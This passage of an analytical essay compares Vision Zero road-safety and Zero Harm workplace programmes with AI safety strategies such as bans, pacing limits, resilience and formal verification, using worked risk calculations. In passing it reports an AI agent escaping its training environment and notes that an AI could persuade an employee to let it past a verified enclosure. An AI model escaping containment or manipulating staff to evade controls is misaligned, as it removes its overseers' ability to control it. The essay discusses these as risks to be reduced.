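| Moderately busy | $60 million | 6 | $10 million |
| Quiet | $50 million | 1 | $50 million |

With $100 million, an authority would put barriers on the busy roads and then the moderately busy ones, preventing 26 deaths, whether it ranked measures by cost or tried to get as near to zero deaths as it could. The two approaches differ only over the next $50 million. A cost-benefit analyst using the U.S. Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death prevented would spend that money on something other than the quiet roads, while a strict believer in Vision Zero would build barriers there.

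Zero-risk bias would differ from both. An authority with the bias might start with the quiet roads, because that would eliminate deaths there. It would then have enough left for the busy roads and a sixth of the moderately busy ones, and would prevent about 22 deaths instead of 26.

Swedish engineers did nearly the opposite. They started with head-on collisions on fast two-lane roads, one of the largest causes of death, and accepted more minor crashes in return. Trafikanalys found that few people died in 2025 on roads with the highest speed limits, where a barrier now separates most drivers from oncoming traffic. Fatal crashes happened most often on roads with limits of 70 and 80 km/h. Sweden is also far from the last step to zero. At 1.9 deaths a year per 100,000 people, someone who lives to 80 has about a 1 in 660 chance of dying in traffic. That is roughly 1,500 times the lifetime risk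 of 1 in a million that American regulators often treat as negligible.

This doesn't fully answer Elvik. His 2003 calculation suggests that the authorities passed over some of the most cost-effective measures, but it can't show that the goal of zero was the reason, since local politics also affects where road money goes. His broader argument about mortality assumes that any loss of income shortens lives in proportion. Critics point out that money spent on barriers is also income for the people who build them, and that how long people live depends on much besides national income.

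If preventing one death on quiet roads would take $50 million, and a hospital or another road authority could still prevent deaths for $2 million each, the same money would prevent 25 deaths there. Reaching zero road deaths would eliminate only one category of risk, much as a vaccine can give complete protection against only one strain. Defenders of Vision Zero reply that nobody applies this arithmetic to airlines and railways, where governments already treat every death as unacceptable. Governments could resolve that inconsistency by spending less on the last risks of flying instead of more on roads.

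In practice Sweden has never given safety the absolute priority that the theory suggests. Doing so would have meant closing the roads. Since 2009 one of the country's two main transport goals has combined road safety with health and the environment. The other is to let people travel.

### Zero harm at work

Many employers have a similar goal, which they call Zero Harm, Mission Zero or Target Zero. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017), in *Vision Zero*, define it as the assumption that all accidents, harm and work-related diseases are preventable, and a commitment to prevent them. They regard zero as the direction of a long process and warn employers against making it a target that managers must hit, especially one tied to bonuses. They advise employers to look for early signs of danger instead of mainly counting injuries, to encourage workers to learn from mistakes, and to use different methods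 for different hazards, because the precautions that prevent falls don't prevent explosions.

Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, found that people on British building sites understood zero targets inconsistently, sometimes as a philosophy and sometimes as a number to meet. The programmes may inspire some workers, but others may lose interest because they think zero harm is unattainable in such dangerous work.

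Critics suspect that employers will try to reach zero by adding rules, punishing workers or falsifying the figures. Zwetsloot and colleagues reply that the companies that researchers have studied did none of these things. Their managers asked more questions and gave fewer orders, and their workers had more say than those in other companies with strong safety records. Injuries often fell considerably. But the studies are few, and the companies in them had chosen the goal themselves, so they may already have been keener on safety.

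Sherratt and Dainty, in *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, ask why zero should not be the target if every accident is preventable, and why it is in the name if it is not the target. They propose the name "Innovative Safety" to avoid the argument. They also dispute one of the supporters' success stories, a New Zealand aluminium smelter that cut its injuries while pursuing zero. They say the smelter succeeded by persisting with a standard method: remove a hazard if possible, guard against it if not, and rely on rules and protective clothing last. Any company could do this without the slogan. Supporters could answer that the goal made the managers persist, and one case can't show which side is right.

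### Serious accidents on British building sites

The most direct comparison is Sherratt and Dainty's *UK construction safety* (2017). They judged from company websites which of 20 of Britain's largest contractors had adopted a zero policy, then compared the contractors' reported accidents between 2011 and 2015. *Observations on Zero Harm* (2020), by the accident investigators Neucom, gives the main figures.

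| | Nine contractors with a zero policy | Eleven without |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

Sherratt and Dainty concluded that workers were slightly more likely to suffer a serious accident on a large site with a zero policy, though they rightly urged caution. With this many accidents, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 0.7, so a difference of 1 could well be due to chance. The deaths are also weak evidence, because all four would fall in the zero-policy group about one time in nine even if the risk per pound of turnover were the same in both groups.

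Neucom, which favours zero policies, also disputes the grouping. By its analysis, three of the four deaths happened at one contractor, Laing O'Rourke. The company's website advertised "Mission Zero", but Construction Manager reported that its head of safety called the zero-harm model a logical fallacy, because research had not linked eliminating minor accidents with preventing deaths. Moving Laing O'Rourke to the other group would leave one death among contractors with a zero policy and three among those without. Investigators and courts blamed the deaths on basic failures, such as letting untrained workers operate vehicles, which could occur with or without a zero policy.

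Websites show what a company advertises, so the study can't show what happens when a company takes a zero target seriously. It does cast doubt on the belief that announcing the target makes a site much safer, because the nine contractors did not have a visibly lower rate.

### How a zero target can hide injuries

Suppose a crew of 50 will each get £200 if nobody reports an injury for three months. The first reported injury, even a sprained wrist, costs the crew £10,000, and later reports cost it nothing more, so the pressure not to report is greatest when no injuries have been reported. A bonus that shrank a little with each reported injury would spread that pressure across all reports, though it would still reward workers for not reporting.

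There is little direct evidence that zero programmes cause under-reporting, but plenty that under-reporting is common and depends on how managers behave. In 2008 Tahira Probst and colleagues compared American construction companies' official injury records with the injuries that insurers knew about. Companies with a poor safety climate had failed to record 81 per cent of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47 per cent at companies with a good one. *Problems with safety observation reporting*, a case study of one building site, describes how a system meant to collect warnings from workers eroded their trust in management.

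National figures show that injury counts can be misleading. In *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs for addressing serious injuries*, an opinion piece based on British injury reports, the safety consultant Dominic Cooper (2019) found that injuries causing short absences fell by about 66 per cent over three decades, while deaths and major injuries stayed at around 24,000 a year. Employers had also misclassified about a quarter of the less serious injuries, which they should have reported as major. These figures cover every kind of employer, so the pattern can't be attributed to zero programmes. But it is evidence against a belief behind many of those programmes, that preventing minor injuries also prevents major ones. Managers inferred this from the insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich's 1931 estimate that there were 29 minor injuries for every major one.

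Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, reviewed research on industries whose injury rates had levelled off and which then suffered unexpected fatal accidents. They argued that a near-zero injury record can make an organisation feel invulnerable, keep it attached to outdated practices and discourage reports of bad news. In April 2010, managers visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig partly to mark seven years without an accident that made a worker miss a day's work. The rig exploded that evening, killing 11 people.

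Even an honest record of zero may not mean much. At a rate of six serious accidents per £1 billion of work, a £50 million project would have 0.3 on average, so about three in four such projects would finish without any through luck alone.

A target that counts every injury can also direct money to the wrong risks. Suppose a site has 20 cut hands a year and a 1 in 50 yearly chance of a fatal crane collapse. Preventing the cuts would reduce the count from 20 to zero. Halving the risk of a collapse would leave the count unchanged in almost every year, although most people would value it far more. Swedish road planners avoid this mistake by aiming only to prevent deaths and serious injuries, so they can build a roundabout even if it leads to more dented cars. A manager whose target includes every cut finger may buy gloves before paying an engineer to inspect the crane.

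## Choosing between AI safety strategies that promise elimination and those that reduce risk

Road planners and site managers who aim for zero deaths and injuries can count them each year, but there is no such record for the outcome people fear most from AI, a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task. Every estimate of its probability is a judgement, and informed people's estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty. Some of the proposed strategies would eliminate the risk if they worked, while others would only reduce it.

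### What the strategies promise

The simplest way to eliminate the risk from superintelligence is never to build it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute advocate in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train AI systems on vast amounts of data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can choose the goals a system ends up with. They conclude that a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone in pursuing its own goals, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. They want a treaty that puts powerful chips under international monitoring and makes it illegal to keep even nine of the best chips of 2024 in a garage.

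In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Such a ban removes the risk only while it lasts and everyone obeys it. If developers used the same methods as before after the ban ended, it would only have postponed the danger.

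Another strategy that aims for zero risk is to build AI that can be proved safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe three components: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a precise specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. They also allow for weaker guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

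Most AI companies rely on measures that reduce risk without promising to eliminate it, such as testing models before release, training them to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring them in use. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous act in ten, and their failures are independent. One act in 1,000 then gets past all three, and a fourth such safeguard would cut that to one in 10,000. But if 1 per cent of dangerous acts would get past every safeguard, about 1.1 per cent get past three and 1.01 per cent get past four, so the fourth adds little.

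Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

One response is pacing, which means slowing development until safety methods catch up. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. Limits that loosen over time accept some risk at every stage, although Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender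 human control, which sounds like a promise of elimination. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it vastly exceeded human understanding.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's plan does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026) called the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. But one lab's pause is little evidence that its rivals would stop too.

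The proposal also needs a way to measure progress. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the equivalent figures for Anthropic, the rival lab he co-founded, and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He noted that perplexity covers only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage where models learn to solve science problems and write code. He called it an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A common objection to such a limit is that models could keep improving through later training while their perplexity stayed the same.

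How much a cap on perplexity would delay AI progress depends on how much models can improve at the same perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall. If the leading labs' models behave similarly, which Ivanov calls far from given, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Two years' progress would then take up to 3.8 years (2.7 to 5.7 given the uncertainty in the estimate). The extra time lowers the risk only if people use it to make AI safer.

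Resilience means preparing society to withstand harm from AI, no matter whose system causes it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected of the available defences and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think that aligning models or preventing their spread will be enough. They accept that slowing technological change can provide valuable time, but they criticise treating slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a separate species. They warned that, if this is right, drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters worse.

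### How safe people want a machine to be

A direct test of zero-risk bias in this debate would give people figures for two AI policies, one that eliminated a small risk and one that prevented more harm overall, and ask them to choose. Polls ask less precise questions. The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults along with its 2025 statement, and 64 per cent of them thought that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Respondents could give either answer without giving up any safety, so their answers can't reveal the bias.

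Research on self-driving cars comes closer, because participants accept or refuse a machine at a stated risk. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, either from human drivers or from self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate both equally. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. The study did not offer them zero risk.

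Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) traced such demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. The second reason makes sense for people who are right about their driving, since someone who crashes half as often as average would be less safe in a car that crashes 40 per cent less often than average. Across a whole country, though, waiting for near-perfect cars can lead to more deaths. In most of the futures that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation simulated in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Kapoor and colleagues similarly cite resistance to self-driving cars as a case in which defending the status quo holds back progress.

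Cars are a poor guide to superintelligence in one important respect. A crash kills a few people, and engineers can study it and improve the next car. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a failure with superintelligence would leave no chance to try again, and someone who shares that fear has good reason to demand far more safety before the first attempt.

### Two examples with invented risks

Suppose two independent dangers could each cause a catastrophe this century. There is a 2 per cent chance that terrorists use AI to make a devastating pathogen, and an 8 per cent chance that a lab loses control of its most powerful system. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.92, or 9.84 per cent.

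A government can afford either to eliminate a 2 per cent risk of a pathogen catastrophe or to halve an 8 per cent risk of losing control of AI. Eliminating the pathogen risk leaves a total risk of 8 per cent. Halving the other leaves 1 − 0.98 × 0.96, or 5.92 per cent, and so lowers the total by more than twice as much. Eliminating the 2 per cent risk lowers the total by only 1.84 points, because loss of control would sometimes happen anyway. Cutting the risk of losing control by about a quarter, from 8 to 6.1 per cent, would do as much good as eliminating the pathogen risk.

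The next choice concerns a single danger with a 10 per cent risk. A ban would end it but has only a 30 per cent chance of working, and if it fails, the risk stays at 10 per cent. The expected risk under the ban is therefore 0.7 × 10, or 7 per cent. Safeguards that are sure to halve the risk would leave it at 5 per cent. The ban leaves a lower expected risk only if its chance of working is above 50 per cent.

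The answer depends on what happens when a plan fails. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and keeps the ban's chance of working at 30 per cent.

| Assumption | Risk left by the ban | Risk left by safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 7% | 5% |
| A failed ban still slows development and lowers the risk to 7% | 4.9% | 5% |
| A failed ban drives development into secret and raises the risk to 12% | 8.4% | 5% |
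| Safeguards have only a 60% chance of halving the risk | 7% | 7% |
| Labs adopt the safeguards if the ban fails | 3.5% | 5% |
| The risk starts at 95%, and safeguards lower it only to 90% | 66.5% | 90% |

The last row roughly matches the views of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think catastrophe is very likely without a ban and have little faith in safeguards. On those assumptions, pursuing a ban is the better plan even if it is unlikely to succeed, and a person can prefer it without any special attachment to zero risk. Kapoor and colleagues, who expect capable models to remain widely available, would presumably put a ban's chance of working much lower. The two camps can therefore disagree about strategy while both try to minimise expected harm, and the published arguments are mostly about which figures are right. Someone would show zero-risk bias only by accepting an opponent's figures and still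 choosing the plan that left more risk.

The fifth row matters for anyone who sees the choice as all or nothing. If campaigning for a ban doesn't stop labs from improving their safeguards, trying both is better than either alone. But governments have limited attention, and they might discover too late that a ban had failed, for example if a country built superintelligence in secret.

These figures leave out the benefits a ban would give up if AI turned out well. OpenAI, which has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, also expects advanced AI to speed up the discovery of medicines and solve long-standing scientific problems. A ban on superintelligence that still allowed weaker AI would keep only some of those benefits.

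### When a risk comes back every century

The best argument for elimination applies to risks that recur, like a game of Russian roulette that someone has to play repeatedly.

Suppose that humanity faces the same probability r of extinction in every century. Let N be the expected number of centuries it lasts, counting the one in which it ends. Humanity gets the present century, and with probability 1 − r it survives to face the same prospects again, so

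N = 1 + (1 − r) × N, which gives N = 1/r.

Humanity can expect to last 50 centuries at a constant extinction risk of 2 per cent per century, 100 centuries at 1 per cent and 200 at 0.5 per cent. Cutting the risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent adds twice as many centuries as cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent, although it removes half as much risk. At zero, the expected number of centuries has no limit. Ordinary expected value therefore gives someone who cares about how long humanity lasts a reason to value the same reduction more when the risk is nearer zero. This does not apply to a one-off risk, where each percentage point removed adds the same chance of survival.

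The philosopher Toby Ord works through this kind of model in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020) and points out that the gain depends on lowering the risk in every century. Eliminating the risk in this century alone adds only one century to humanity's expected future, however large the risk was, because the old risk returns in the next. David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) develops this into an objection to claims that reducing extinction risk now has enormous value. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds half a century if every later century carries a 2 per cent risk, but only a twentieth of a century if the later risk is 20 per cent. People who think extinction is likely in every century should therefore expect less from making one century safer.

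The example below shows how much the duration matters. It assumes a 2 per cent risk from AI each century and an independent 0.5 per cent risk from everything else, such as engineered pandemics, which no AI policy would remove.

| Policy towards AI | Expected centuries if it lasts one century | Expected centuries if it lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Safeguards that are certain to halve the risk | 40.6 | 66.9 |
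| A ban with a 30% chance of working | 40.4 | 88.1 |
| A ban that is certain to work | 41.0 | 200 |

If the policies last a century, the safeguards do better than the uncertain ban, which would need a 50 per cent chance of working to match them, as in the one-off example. If the policies last for ever, the ban needs only about a 17 per cent chance. Expected survival time under a successful ban is 200 centuries, rather than unlimited, because a risk of 0.5 per cent per century remains.

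A permanent ban is much harder to arrange than a long one. If a ban started out fully effective but had a 10 per cent chance each century of collapsing for good, it would give about 47 centuries, well below the 66.9 from safeguards that permanently halved the risk. Safeguards can lapse too, so the comparison depends on which would last longer. A ban would have to hold as chips grew cheaper and more people learned how to use them, while safeguards would have to keep up with more capable AI.

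Ord believes that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, and that the risk could fall sharply rather than stay constant if humanity gets through it. In that case, surviving this century is worth far more. If later centuries carried a risk of only 0.1 per cent each, every percentage point removed from this century's risk would add 10 centuries. But the last point would add no more than the tenth, so the premium for reaching zero disappears. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for expecting such a steep fall.

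The risk from superintelligence may be closer to a one-off than a recurring risk. This would be the case if the danger lies mainly in building the first such system, and a safe one would then prevent others from being built carelessly. The risk recurs if every generation can build a new system and make its own mistakes. People who expect a well-controlled superintelligence to protect humanity from pandemics or nuclear war have a further objection to a permanent ban, since it would leave those risks in place.

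The argument also depends on caring about distant centuries. If only humanity's survival over the next 100 years matters, cutting a recurring risk from 1 per cent per century to zero is worth the same as cutting it from 2 to 1. If survival over ten centuries matters, eliminating the last 1 per cent is worth about a tenth more than the cut from 2 to 1, and over a hundred centuries it is worth 2.7 times as much.

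### What a proof eliminates

Guaranteed-safe designs might eliminate the risk without giving up the technology. The closest working example is the formal verification of software, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Keane Lucas and colleagues describe how Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote such proofs for 123 widely used open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem.

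The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can find faults but can't prove that a program has none. An input of just 16 bytes has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying a billion of them every second would take more than 10²² years. Claude instead proved that whole ranges of input cause no crash, and a small, trusted program called Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

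EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the exact limits of the guarantee. The proofs show that each of 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. This holds when the program runs one task at a time with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The proofs don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs, such as wrong answers that don't cause a crash. They eliminate one kind of failure under stated conditions, so reading "verified" as "safe" is the same mistake as treating a vaccine against one strain as protection against the whole disease.

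Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should speak only of verifying particular properties of a piece of software, never of verifying the software itself. A proof needs no human reviewer, but it relies on definitions, a model of the machine and a proof checker, each of which could contain errors. Because a proof makes a claim about every possible input, a single error in any of these can undermine the whole proof. Proving facts about the compiled program, as Anthropic and Theorem did, removes the need to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, but the models of the processor and of Linux still have to be right.

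The part people have to trust can be small compared with the proof. In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues reported in *AlphaProof Code* that AI agents at Google DeepMind had proved security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal, including that it protects past messages if someone later steals a key. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof. People have to trust the specifications and machine models the proof depends on, which come to about 26,000 lines, or 0.4 per cent of the total. The proofs rule out every attack that would violate the properties they cover, which no amount of testing could do.

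Under the rule for conditional protection, the value of such a proof is roughly the share of the total risk it covers times its effectiveness within that share. Suppose that crashes and memory errors account for 60 per cent of a library's security risk, that the verified test programs reach 80 per cent of the code where those faults could lie, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that an error in the trusted part makes the proof worthless. The proof then removes 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 46 per cent, of the library's risk. That could easily justify the few weeks the work took, but a manager who believed the risk was zero might drop other protections that were still needed.

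Extending this to a powerful AI would be much harder, because somebody would have to write down what "safe" means. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, whose behaviour engineers can specify precisely, and a user interface to the seat, for which no formula exists. Not harming people looks more like the seat in this respect. If the specification left out some kind of harm, the AI could cause that harm while the proof still held. The model of the world would also have to describe how people, markets and governments react to what the AI does.

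Proofs about the software around an AI are more realistic, at least for now. Engineers could prove that the program enclosing an AI never passes on a message without permission. If the proof's model of the machine was accurate, that would rule out an escape through a flaw in the program, but the AI might still persuade an employee to grant permission.
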